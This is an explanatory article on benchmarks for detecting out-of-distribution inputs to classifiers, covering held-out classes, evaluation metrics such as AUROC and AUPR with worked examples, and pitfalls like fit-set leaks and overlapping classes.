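# Out-of-distribution detection benchmarks: held-out classes, withheld seasons, unrelated datasets and corrupted inputs

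## What is an out-of-distribution test set, and how is a detector scored on it?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data used to train a machine-learning model. For example, if a network trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle receives a photograph of a house number, the system should flag it instead of classifying it as a truck. Data from the same source and classes as the training set are in-distribution (ID). An OOD benchmark mixes ID inputs with inputs that researchers have labelled OOD, and measures how well a detector tells the two apart. Early benchmarks tested classifiers of images, text and speech, and benchmarks now also cover tables of sensor readings, medical scans and models that estimate depth from a photograph.

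### Why unfamiliar inputs get confident answers

Most classifiers end in a step called the softmax, which turns a raw score for each class (a logit) into a probability. It takes the exponential of every logit and divides each result by their sum. The probabilities of the known classes therefore add up to one for any input, leaving no probability for "none of these". The exponential also magnifies gaps between logits. With two classes, logits of 2 and 1 become 73% and 27%, while logits of 10 and 5 become 99.3% and 0.7%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a classifier of handwritten digits that was fed random noise gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

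*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a network's confidence can grow with distance from the training data. The proof covers a very common family of networks, those built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays within a single piece, where every logit changes linearly. Unless two classes happen to have identical slopes there, one logit's lead over the rest grows without limit and its softmax probability approaches 1. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values normally lie between 0 and 1, but many columns in a table of measurements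 have no such ceiling.

### OOD by decision

A detector gives each input a number, called the out-of-distribution (OOD) score. Here a high score means the input is familiar, though some papers use the opposite convention. The user picks a threshold and rejects inputs that score below it. To evaluate the scores, researchers need test inputs that someone has already labelled as in-distribution or out-of-distribution.

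In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) define OOD separately for each dataset because, they argue, any absolute boundary would presuppose a perfect detector. For skin lesions, they trained a classifier on photographs free of ink marks, rulers and colour charts, then labelled photographs with ink or colour charts as OOD. The inked photographs would have been ID if the researchers had left them in the training set.

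What counts as OOD can also depend on the model's task. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021) accept such a definition in *Natural Posterior Network*. They warn that their detector would probably miss a change of colour if the task were to classify shapes, because the features the model learns for that task need not record colour.

Researchers obtain out-of-distribution inputs in five main ways. *Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) used four of them, and the 2021 paper added withheld seasons.

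| Source of the OOD inputs | Example |
|---|---|
| Held-out classes | Two of the eleven classes in Sensorless Drive, a table of electric-motor readings |
| Withheld periods | Winter, spring and autumn records of bicycle rentals, for a model trained on summer |
| Unrelated datasets | House numbers (the SVHN dataset), for a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles |
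| Corruptions | CIFAR-10 photographs degraded in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity |
| Out-of-range inputs | Images with pixel values left at 0–255, for a model trained on values from 0 to 1 |

No test set can represent all OOD data, which includes everything outside the training distribution. Charpentier and colleagues (2020) call it impossible to characterise this infinite range with an explicit dataset. They were objecting to detectors that train on sample OOD data, but the same problem applies to testing, so a published score describes one detector on one pairing of ID and OOD data.

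### Two kinds of shift, and some neighbouring tasks

The five constructions change different things about the input. Semantic shift is a change in what the input shows, typically a new class. Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look or are distributed while the labels keep their meaning. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a bicycle shown to a system that has no bicycle category. Its example of covariate shift is a system deployed at night, when the categories are familiar but performance may drop. If x is the input and y is the label, covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y | x), while semantic shift adds values of y that were absent from training.

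Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift at all. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) treats semantic shift as the mainstream subject, since people usually want a classifier to handle a new style of picture rather than refuse it. The paper makes exceptions for high-risk work such as medical imaging, and offers a broader definition of OOD inputs as those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Practice has since moved towards testing both kinds of shift. *OODBench* (2026) describes a gradual move from detecting unseen classes to detecting failures caused by either kind. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, as its ID data, with eight datasets for semantic shift and three altered versions of ImageNet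 for covariate shift.

Researchers also grade OOD data by difficulty. Near-OOD data closely resemble the training classes, while far-OOD data barely resemble them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) places the datasets SSB-hard and NINCO in the near group for ImageNet classifiers, and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, in the far group. Anthony and colleagues found exceptions to the usual assumption that greater similarity makes detection harder. Many detectors picked out red ink on skin photographs more easily than black ink, although red is closer to the colour of the lesions.

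Three neighbouring tasks share much of this vocabulary:

- Anomaly detection treats all the normal data as one body and looks for departures from it. It does not require the system to tell the normal classes apart.
- Open-set recognition asks a classifier to sort the known classes correctly and to reject unknown ones, which in classification is nearly the same problem as detecting semantic shift. According to Yang and colleagues, the main difference lies in custom: its benchmarks usually split one dataset by class, while OOD detection borrows a second dataset.
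- OOD generalisation makes the opposite demand, that the model keep giving correct answers after the shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) cites WILDS, a benchmark of real-world shifts in medical images, satellite pictures and text, as an example. There the measure is performance on the shifted data, and nobody asks the model to flag anything.

### What the detector measures

The simplest OOD score is the softmax confidence, the probability of the top class. It can work even though networks are confident about noise, because a detector only has to rank in-distribution inputs above OOD ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel ran a CIFAR-10 classifier on photographs of scenes, and its average confidence was 72% even though the scenes belonged to none of its classes. But a random CIFAR-10 image still received higher confidence than a random scene about 95% of the time.

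A second score measures how much the predictions of several networks differ. Researchers train the networks on the same data from different starting points, because networks that agree near the training data may diverge elsewhere. In the 2020 paper, Charpentier and colleagues used ten networks and took the inverse of the variance in the predicted class's probability, so close agreement counts as familiarity. They also tested dropout, a version that needs less computation, which runs one network ten times with a random quarter of its units switched off.

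Some detectors use distance in feature space instead of output probabilities. A network's inner layers turn each input into a list of numbers, its features, and the detector measures how far these lie from the features of the training data. Some methods measure the distance to the nearest training examples. Others use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the centre of a class, scaled by the spread of the data, so that a difference counts for less along a direction in which the training data vary widely. In a skin-lesion test by Anthony and colleagues, a Mahalanobis detector had a 31.5% higher AUROC (a measure of ranking, defined below) for red ink than for black. The scaling may explain this gap, as they found that differences in ink colour tend to lie along directions of wide spread, where the Mahalanobis distance gives them too little weight.

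The two Charpentier papers use a density. In Posterior Network, an encoder first compresses the input to a short vector z. For each class c, a normalizing flow (a flexible, trainable formula for a probability density) then estimates how densely the training examples of that class crowd around z. The method multiplies this density by N_c, the number of training examples in the class:

β_c = N_c · P(z | c)

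The result is a pseudo-count, roughly the number of examples of class c that support the model's prediction at that point. The method adds 1 to the count for every class and uses the total over all classes, called the "evidence", as the OOD score. Suppose there are ten classes, and only one, with 5,000 training examples, has any density near z. At a density of 0.1, the pseudo-count is 500 and the predicted probability of the class is 501/510, or 98%. At a density of 0.00002, the pseudo-count is 0.1 and the probability is 1.1/10.1, about 11%, close to an even split over ten classes. Because a density must integrate to one, raising it around the training examples lowers it elsewhere.

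Natural Posterior Network replaces the separate densities with a single one, multiplied by a fixed "certainty budget", and predicts the class probabilities separately. Charpentier and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the encoder and the density, the evidence in this design falls to zero as an input grows without limit. The softmax confidence of a ReLU network instead approaches 1 as the input grows.

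Both papers report two scores for each test, one for aleatoric uncertainty and one for epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, a scrawl that could be a 0 or a 6 stays ambiguous no matter how many digits are in the training set. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about the input, as with a picture of an unknown object. The aleatoric score is the top class probability or, in the later paper, the entropy of the prediction, which measures how evenly the prediction spreads over the classes. Both papers use the evidence as the epistemic score.

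None of these quantities directly measures whether an input is OOD. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that uncertainty-based methods mistake high uncertainty for being OOD, and that feature-based methods make the same mistake with distance. The ambiguous scrawl, for example, is uncertain but in-distribution, while a distance score would miss an unknown object whose features are close to those of a known class. Li and colleagues hold that such errors are irreducible, and that larger models and more data do not remove the mismatch.

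### AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 on ten inputs

Suppose a test set holds four ID and six OOD inputs, and a detector ranks them as follows, from most to least familiar.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Label | ID | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD | OOD |

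AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the detector ranks a random ID input as more familiar than a random OOD input. Four ID inputs and six OOD inputs make 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The first two ID inputs each rank above all six OOD inputs, the third ranks above five and the fourth above three, so the detector orders 20 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Many papers report AUROC multiplied by 100.

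FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. With only four ID inputs, the threshold has to accept all of them, so it drops to 0.50. Three of the six OOD inputs score above that threshold, so FPR95 is also 0.50. Two of those three are accepted only because the threshold has to include the ID input at rank 7.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, requires a choice of positive class. Both Charpentier papers use ID as the positive class, and this example does the same. Going down the ranking, recall is the share of ID inputs accepted so far, and precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID. A common way to compute the area, called average precision, is to average the precision at each ID input. Here that gives (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/7)/4 = 0.83, which matches the AUROC only by coincidence. If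 OOD is the positive class and the ranking is reversed, the same detector has an AUPR of 0.90, while its AUROC stays at 0.83.

On real test sets, AUPR can differ greatly depending on whether ID or OOD is the positive class. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on film reviews and used product reviews as OOD data. The AUPR was 99 out of 100 with ID as positive and 60 with OOD as positive. ID inputs made up 89% of that test set, so guessing would have scored 89 in the first case and 11 in the second. In another of their tests, which set words from newspapers against words from weblogs, the AUPR was 88 and the AUROC was 61, but guessing would have scored an AUPR of 86.

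### Chance and the worst possible AUPR

The chance level of AUPR is the share of the positive class in the test set, p. A detector that gives all ten toy inputs the same score can only accept them all together, with a precision of 4/10, so its AUPR is 0.40. A shuffled ranking comes to the same figure on a large test set, because any slice off the top contains ID inputs in roughly their overall proportion. (With only ten inputs, lucky early hits lift the average precision of shuffled rankings to about 0.53 in the mean.)

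A completely reversed ranking, with every OOD input above every ID input, has an AUROC of 0 and an FPR95 of 1. Its AUPR is not zero. Before such a detector accepts a share r of the ID inputs, it must already have accepted all the OOD inputs, which make up 1 − p of the test set. Its precision at that point is

rp / (rp + 1 − p)

and averaging this over all values of r from 0 to 1 gives

minimum AUPR = 1 + ((1 − p)/p) · ln(1 − p)

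For p = 0.4 this is 1 + 1.5 × (−0.511), or about 0.23. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues proved the formula and a version for average precision on a finite set in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012). For the toy example, the finite version is (1/7 + 2/8 + 3/9 + 4/10)/4, or 0.28. The two values differ because the example has so few inputs. With 40 ID and 60 OOD inputs, the finite minimum is 0.24.

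The minimum possible AUPR depends on p, the fraction of positive examples in the test set. Boyd and colleagues calculate that raising p from 0.01 to 0.5, for instance by discarding negative examples, adds about 0.3 to the minimum with no change to the algorithm. An AUPR of 0.24 is better than guessing when p is 0.1, but almost as bad as possible when p is 0.4. They propose subtracting the minimum and rescaling so that scores on every test set run from 0 to 1.

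This helps explain some odd scores in the 2021 paper. Charpentier and colleagues report epistemic AUPRs of 23.59 and 23.58 out of 100 for two rival methods on out-of-range inputs for Sensorless Drive, with no measurable spread between runs. The formula gives 23.6 when p is about 0.403. Two different methods are unlikely to get the same mediocre score by chance, so most likely both ranked nearly every out-of-range input as more familiar than every ordinary one.

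## How does leaving classes out of training produce a test set?

The most direct way to obtain out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is to remove one or more classes from a labelled dataset, train on the rest, and use the removed classes as OOD data at test time. Charpentier and colleagues did this for both of their tabular datasets in 2020 because, they wrote, no other datasets came from the same domain. Researchers can test an image classifier on pictures from almost anywhere, but two tables of measurements rarely have the same columns. A held-out class has the same columns and units as the training data and usually comes from the same equipment, so it differs mainly in what it represents.

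### The procedure

1. Choose the held-out classes before looking at any results.
2. Delete their examples from the training set and from the validation set, which researchers use to tune the model and to decide when to stop training.
3. Compute the scaling statistics, such as each column's minimum and maximum, from the remaining training examples.
4. Train the classifier on the remaining classes.
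5. Fit the detector, if it needs fitting, on examples of those same classes (the fit set).
6. Apply the same scaling to the ID test examples and the held-out examples, give every one an OOD score, and compute AUROC, AUPR or FPR95.

Scaling is easy to get wrong. The 2020 paper rescales every column to run from 0 to 1, using the minimum and maximum in the training set. Suppose a brightness column runs from 0 to 140 over all classes, but only to 60 without the brightest class. An example of that class with brightness 120 becomes 0.86 if the researcher computes the maximum before removing the class, and 2.0 if the researcher computes it afterwards. The second value is the right one to use, because a system in use cannot adjust its scaling to a class absent from its training data. It also makes the example much easier to detect, because 2.0 is far outside the training range.

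When the classifier is trained before the detector is fitted, a researcher has to remove the held-out classes from both the training set and the fit set. Removing a class from the first but not the second is an error called a fit-set leak. Posterior Network normally trains its encoder and densities together, so removing the classes once is enough. Charpentier and colleagues also tried a two-stage version, training the network first and fitting the densities afterwards, which lowered the epistemic AUPR on the motor data from 88.7 to 71.8.

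Tuning on the held-out classes is a subtler mistake. On the same motor data, Posterior Network scored 98.0 with the smallest of three flow sizes and 88.7 with the default size. Choosing the size by its score on the held-out classes would have gained nine points over the default, but that gain might not carry over to a different unknown class. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) provides separate classes for tuning. It contains 3.1 million photographs of food and other small objects falling through an industrial sorting machine, and sets aside six of its 444 classes as OOD validation data.

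### Four ways to divide the classes

Researchers must choose how many classes to remove and whether to repeat the experiment with different classes removed. The table compares the usual choices for a dataset with ten equally sized classes, when both the ID and the OOD examples come from the ordinary test split.

| Variant | Classes in training | Models to train | ID share of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
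| Fixed held-out set (here two classes) | 8 | 1 | 80% |
| Each class held out in turn | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| One class against the rest | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Random splits (here six known, four unknown) | 6 | 5, for five splits | 60% |

The last column is also the chance level of AUPR when ID is the positive class, so an AUPR of 0.80 would be no better than chance in the first variant but well above chance in the third.

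Using a fixed held-out set requires the least training, and both Charpentier papers do this, but the result then depends on a single choice of classes. Holding out each class in turn removes this dependence and shows which classes the detector misses, but it requires training one model per class.

Training on one class and testing against all the others is common in anomaly detection. This setup rules out detectors that rank inputs by softmax confidence, because a softmax over a single class gives a probability of 1 for every input. Detectors must use another score, such as distance or density.

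Open-set recognition generally uses random splits. A common protocol for CIFAR-10 draws six known and four unknown classes at random and averages the results over five such draws. There are 210 possible draws, and their difficulty varies a good deal. In one of them, the four unknown classes are exactly the four vehicles, so the classifier is trained only on animals. In 112 of them, exactly one of "cat" and "dog" is unknown, so the detector has to reject an animal that closely resembles one it was trained on. Five random draws may include many such pairs or few. Results for two methods are therefore comparable only if they come from the same five draws, and a difference of a point or two between papers that used different draws may be due to the draws alone.

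### Is "sky" too easy?

Segment is the smaller of the two tabular datasets in the 2020 paper. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Image Segmentation* (1990), it contains 2,310 three-by-three-pixel patches from seven outdoor photographs. The classes are brickface, sky, foliage, cement, window, path and grass, and mldata's *datasets-UCI segment* lists 330 patches for each. Charpentier and colleagues left "sky" out of training.

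A single column might be enough to separate sky from the other six classes, because sky tends to be bright and blue and to lie near the top of a photograph. One column records how high in the photograph the patch lies. Others record its average red, green and blue values, and another its "excess blue", defined as 2B − (G + R). Charpentier and colleagues do not report whether any one column is enough. Checking would take a few minutes and no neural network, since each column can be used in turn as the OOD score and its AUROC computed. If any column's AUROC were close to 1 (or to 0, which only means that the direction is reversed), a threshold on that column could replace the detector.

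Even so, most detectors in the paper did badly on "sky". With a 20% test split, the six remaining classes supply 396 ID test rows. If all 330 sky patches are used as OOD data, the ID share is 396/726, so guessing would score an AUPR of 54.5 out of 100, and the worst possible ranking would score 34.3. Posterior Network scored 98.1, the ensemble 58.1 and dropout 43.1. Distribution Distillation, which trains one network to imitate an ensemble, scored 35.8.

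The scaling may be part of the reason. If sky patches are brighter than everything in the training set, their scaled values exceed 1, and beyond the training range a ReLU network's confidence can grow while a fitted density falls. So if one column is enough to separate "sky" from the training classes, a high score on this test is only weak evidence that a detector would find less obvious novelties, but a low score is strong evidence against the detector.

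### Working out chance on Sensorless Drive

The larger table, a harder case, comes from *Dataset for Sensorless Drive Diagnosis* (Bator, 2013) and has 58,509 rows. Bator measured the current drawn by an electric motor whose components were intact or defective in various ways, which gives 11 classes. Each class covers 12 operating conditions with different speeds and loads. Bator decomposed the current signals, cut the results into short sub-sequences, and calculated the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of each.

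Both Charpentier papers remove the last two classes. The 2020 paper numbers them 10 and 11, and the 2021 paper numbers them 9 and 10, probably because it counts from zero. Neither paper reports what guessing would score, but it can be calculated from the class sizes.

*Fault Diagnosis Based on Chemical Sensor Data* uses six of the 11 classes for a different purpose and reports 5,319 rows for each. The full dataset has 58,509 rows, which is 11 times 5,319, so the other five classes must also average 5,319 rows, and most likely all 11 are the same size.

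Let K be the number of classes, k the number held out, and t the fraction of ID data reserved for testing. If the classes are equal and every held-out row serves as OOD data, the ID share of the test set is

p = (K − k)t / ((K − k)t + k)

The 2020 paper reserves 20% for testing, so the ID share of the test set is p = 1.8/3.8, or 47.4%, with about 9,574 ID rows and 10,638 OOD rows. The 2021 paper reserves 15% for datasets that have no official test split, so p = 1.35/3.35, or 40.3%, with about 7,181 ID rows and the same 10,638 OOD rows.

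| Epistemic AUPR on the held-out classes | 2020 paper | 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 47.4 | 40.3 |
| Worst possible | 28.7 | 23.6 |
| Dropout | 40.6 | 32.6 |
| Ensemble | 50.6 | 32.6 |
| Posterior Network | 88.7 | 92.6 |
| Natural Posterior Network | – | 79.5 |

The calculation assumes that the researchers used all the held-out rows. If they had used only the 20% or 15% that would have fallen in the test split, the ID share p would be 9/11, or 82%, and even the worst possible ranking would score about 62. Many of the published scores are far lower, so they must have used more. The lowest epistemic score in the 2020 comparison, 31.2 for Distribution Distillation, is possible only if the ID share is about 51% or less, which means that at least about 87% of the held-out rows were in the test. For the 2021 paper, 40.3% is also the ID share that fits its two odd scores on out-of-range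 inputs, as it would be if that test used the same number of OOD rows.

Compared with these levels, the ensemble was barely better than guessing in 2020 and clearly worse in 2021. An AUPR below chance means that held-out rows are concentrated at the top of the ranking, among the inputs the detector rates as most familiar. The five networks agreed more about motor conditions they had never seen than about many ordinary test rows. Yet the same ensemble classified the nine known conditions with 98.8% accuracy. One plausible explanation is that the unseen conditions fall well inside the region that every network assigns to some known class, while ordinary rows near a boundary between two known classes produce small disagreements. The 2021 paper reports AUROC for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the bicycle data but not for this table, so there is no second measure to confirm the reading.

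About seven points of the ensemble's fall from 50.6 to 32.6 come from the change in the test split, which lowered the chance level. The papers also used different numbers of networks (ten, then five) and different scaling (a 0–1 range, then zero mean and unit variance), so the fall should not be read as an 18-point decline in the method. Rescaled as Boyd and colleagues proposed, here to run from 0 to 100, the ensemble scores 31 in 2020 and 12 in 2021, where guessing would score 26 and 22. Posterior Network scores 84 and 90.

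Its lead is far too large to be due to chance, but the way the rows were made may inflate it. Bator cut the signals into sub-sequences, so several rows can come from one recording, and a random split of rows will put some of them in training and others in the ID test set. Rows from the held-out classes come from recordings that contributed nothing to training. A detector that had partly learned to recognise the recordings would therefore score well without having learned much about motor conditions. Splitting by recording instead of by row would remove this advantage, but the published table doesn't identify the recordings.

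### The choice of class sets the difficulty

The ± figures in such papers do not reflect how much the score depends on which classes are held out. Posterior Network (2020) reports a score of 88.7 with a standard error of 0.5, which Charpentier and colleagues obtained by repeating the experiment with five different splits of the rows and different starting points for the network. Every repeat held out the same two of the 11 classes, one of 55 possible pairs. If those two classes happen to resemble each other and nothing else in the table, the other 54 pairs could easily give lower scores.

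For near-OOD tests, image researchers often hold out classes from fine-grained datasets, in which all the classes are variations on one kind of object. CUB-200 contains 200 species of bird, FGVC-Aircraft 102 classes of aircraft, and Stanford Cars 196 classes of car. A classifier trained on half of the bird species has to flag a sparrow whose species was absent from its training data, even though the picture shows the same kind of object in the same kind of setting as the training images.

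Vaze, Han and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark, in *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), to control the difficulty of such splits rather than leave it to chance. For each of three datasets, of birds, aircraft and cars, they fix the training classes and grade the held-out classes by their similarity to them. The grading uses annotated attributes for birds, such as bill shape and wing colour, and label information for aircraft and cars, such as the manufacturer. An aircraft whose manufacturer is absent from training therefore counts as easier than a new variant of a model seen in training. Researchers can report results for easy and hard classes separately to show how quickly a detector's performance falls as the held-out classes become more similar to the training classes.

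The benchmark also has an ImageNet version, which doesn't require removing any classes from training. It takes its OOD classes from the much larger collection that the usual thousand training classes were selected from, and ranks them by their distance from those thousand in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. The nearest classes form the near-OOD set SSB-hard. WordNet distance only approximates visual similarity, since two things can be close in meaning but look quite different. Some candidate classes may also overlap in meaning with the training classes.

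Krumpl and colleagues find that the held-out classes in the fine-grained datasets tend to be either very close to the training classes or very far from them, with little in between. They also find that the datasets are so small that researchers usually start from a network already trained on ImageNet, which may contain similar objects. CUB-200, for example, has 11,788 images, or about 59 per species. If a detector accepts half of the images of one held-out species, the standard error of that figure is about 6.5 percentage points, so most differences between individual species can't be distinguished from sampling noise.

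Their own dataset has at least 659 images in every class, which is enough to avoid that problem. They define four tasks, each with different training classes drawn from the 387 food classes. In each task, the near-OOD data has exactly as many classes as there are food classes left out of training.

| Task | Training classes | Near-OOD classes | ID test images | Near-OOD images | ID share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
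| Almond | 7 | 380 | 2,700 | 190,000 | 1.4% |
| Wheat | 12 | 375 | 23,700 | 187,500 | 11% |
| Kernels | 29 | 358 | 104,400 | 179,000 | 37% |
| Food-grade | 324 | 63 | 97,200 | 31,500 | 76% |

With ID as the positive class, guessing would therefore score an AUPR of 1.4 on Almond and 76 on Food-grade, so AUPR cannot be used to compare the tasks. AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on the ratio of ID to OOD images. The "near" label is also broad. For a classifier of 12 kinds of wheat, it appears to cover sweets and snacks as well as rye and barley, which a layperson might mistake for wheat. Each near-OOD class has 500 images on average, so a detector could miss every image of ten look-alike grains and still reject 97% of the near-OOD data. Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 detectors that work on an already trained classifier and concluded that reliable detection remains unsolved, even for OOD inputs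 that look nothing like the training classes.

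## When is a held-out class not really unseen or not really different?

Holding out a class tests a detector fairly only if the class is new to the system and differs from the remaining classes. Deleting it from the training data does not guarantee either. The network may have already seen images of the class during pretraining, or the data used to fit the detector may still include it. The class may also overlap the remaining classes so heavily that there is little difference to detect. These problems distort scores in different ways, and a check designed for one can miss another.

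### A class left in the fit set

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, accidentally found a fit-set leak while testing a detector on a standard document benchmark. The detector switches off parts of a document classifier in 25 patterns, summarises the effect on its features in 77 numbers, and measures how far those numbers are from those of the ID examples. With memos as the OOD class, its AUROC was 0.326, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. But memos were one of the classifier's training classes, and their training documents were still in the fit set. The detector correctly ranked memos as familiar, and its AUROC was low because the benchmark labelled them OOD.

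Balachandran then deleted the memos, retrained the classifier and refitted the detector, and the AUROC for the same class rose to 0.911. A quicker fix kept the classifier and the fit set but replaced memos as the held-out class with advertisements, which were absent from training. This gave an AUROC of 0.936.

A leaked class is just another ID class, so its AUROC should be 0.5 on average, but individual classes can score higher or lower. Suppose a detector is fitted on ten equally large classes, and a researcher calls each of them OOD in turn and compares it with the other nine. For any two classes, the chance that the first ranks above the second and the chance of the reverse add up to 1, so the ten AUROCs must average 0.5. Classes near the centre of the training data score below 0.5 and those near the edge score above it, so memos, which scored below 0.5, were probably a central class.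 In a later experiment with 20 deliberate leaks, Balachandran's Mahalanobis AUROCs ranged from 0.25 to 0.76, and their mean works out at 0.50.

### Testing for a leak

Anyone who has the fit set's class labels can check whether they include the OOD class. Balachandran proposes a test that uses stored features and doesn't require retraining the network. It compares the AUROC of a supervised probe with that of the better of two unsupervised detectors. The probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled ID and OOD examples and scored on different examples. The detectors use only the fit set; one is based on the Mahalanobis distance and the other on the distance to the nearest examples. The test reports a leak if the probe's AUROC is at least 0.95 and the better detector's is below 0.65.

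A probe can easily find a leaked class because the classifier has already learned to separate that class from the others. A new class that detectors miss will often be hard for the probe to find too. Three of Balachandran's results show this pattern. The unsupervised column here also includes the detector based on 77 numbers.

| OOD class | Supervised probe | Best unsupervised detector |
|---|---|---|
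| Memos, left in the fit set | 1.000 | 0.634 |
| Memos, deleted before retraining | 0.985 | 0.937 |
| Posts about Mac hardware, deleted before retraining | 0.882 | 0.595 |

The Mac hardware posts, from a collection of newsgroup messages, are a difficult but valid held-out class. The detectors do as badly on them as on the leaked memos, and only the probe's lower score distinguishes the two cases.

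To validate the test, Balachandran fine-tuned two types of network, each on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The test detected 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and passed 31 of 32 clean controls. Both missed leaks involved the CIFAR-10 class "cat", one on each type of network. The cat class seems to lie near the edge of the training data. Its unsupervised score stayed above 0.75 even with its examples in the fit set, so any test that looks for low scores will miss leaks of this kind.

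Twenty of the clean controls used the same networks and classes as the leaks and differed only in the fit set. Removing the class from the fit set raised the best unsupervised AUROC from 0.25–0.78 to 0.81–1.00, which is strong evidence that the fit set caused the low scores. But these controls are easier than a true held-out class, because the network had still trained on the class and learned to distinguish it. The CIFAR-10 controls all scored at least 0.99. Li and colleagues trained a network on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, and a Mahalanobis detector scored 0.537 on dogs. They deliberately chose a hard case, but the comparison suggests that removing a class only from the fit set can produce a score that is much too high.

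The validation is also narrow, because its 52 settings share only four networks. Balachandran gives a 95% interval of 70% to 97% for the share of leaks found. When the test used the classifier's ordinary features, as Balachandran recommends, it flagged the original memo leak in only two of five runs. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a split is free of leaks.

Balachandran also ran the test on 24 standard pairs of image datasets, and it flagged one, a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. This was a false alarm, in the same setting that had failed among the clean controls. CIFAR-10's broad categories largely fall within the range of CIFAR-100's finer ones, so the detectors performed poorly even without a leak. The audit shows that false alarms are rare on such pairs, but it provides little evidence of how common leaks are, because OOD images from a separate dataset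 were never in the fit set. Leaks are a risk in splits made from a single dataset, and nobody has yet surveyed those on a large scale.

### Signals that only labels reveal

After correcting the leak, Balachandran compared probes and detectors in 19 clean settings covering images, text and documents. The probes scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and the unsupervised detectors usually scored lower. The gap was 0.001 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, between 0.02 and 0.10 for most near-OOD classes, and 0.29 for the Mac hardware posts. Balachandran uses the term "decodable but not detectable" for signals that probes pick up better than detectors do.

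Suppose, for example, that the features are 77 independent numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that OOD inputs differ only in the first number, which has a mean of 3. A probe trained on the labels learns to use the first number and reaches an AUROC of about 0.98. A Mahalanobis detector isn't trained on those labels, so it adds up the squares of all 77 numbers. The total averages 77 for ID inputs and 86 for OOD inputs, but its standard deviation is 12 to 14, so the AUROC is only about 0.69.

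Li and colleagues found the same problem with ImageNet classifiers. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the feature directions that best exposed a given OOD dataset raised AUROC on that dataset by more than ten points on average, but made detection of other OOD datasets worse. Choosing these directions requires knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like, which isn't possible for a detector in use. The probe's score therefore shows that the features contain the information, but an unsupervised detector should not be expected to match that score.

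### A class that overlaps the others

Even a class that is absent from both the training set and the fit set can be a poor test if it looks too much like the rest. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, studied the version of the hold-out procedure in which each class is left out in turn and the detector learns from the other classes without labels. They propose a measure of overlap called neighbourhood class leakage. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with a fit-set leak.) For each example, it is the share of the k nearest neighbours that belong to a different class:

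ℓ_k(i) = (number of the k nearest neighbours of example i with a different label) / k

A dataset's leakage is the average over all its examples. Here are six points on a line, from two classes A and B, with k = 2.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | A | A | B | A | B | B |
| Two nearest neighbours | A, B | A, B | A, B | B, B | A, B | B, A |
| Leakage | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

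The average is 3.5/6, or 0.58. If the two classes formed separate clumps, it would be 0. If ten equally large classes were completely mixed, about nine in ten neighbours would have a different label, so the leakage would be about 0.9.

Ascárate and colleagues measured leakage on three datasets, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). They measured it both in the raw pixels and in a compressed version of each image that a network had learned without labels. They then held out each class in turn and ran three standard detectors. With ten classes and three detectors, each row of the table summarises 30 results.

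| Dataset and representation | Leakage | Results with AUROC below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, pixels | 0.24 | 3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, compressed | 0.23 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 0.76 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, compressed | 0.79 | 50% |
| Imagenette, pixels | 0.78 | 43% |
| Imagenette, compressed | 0.84 | 50% |

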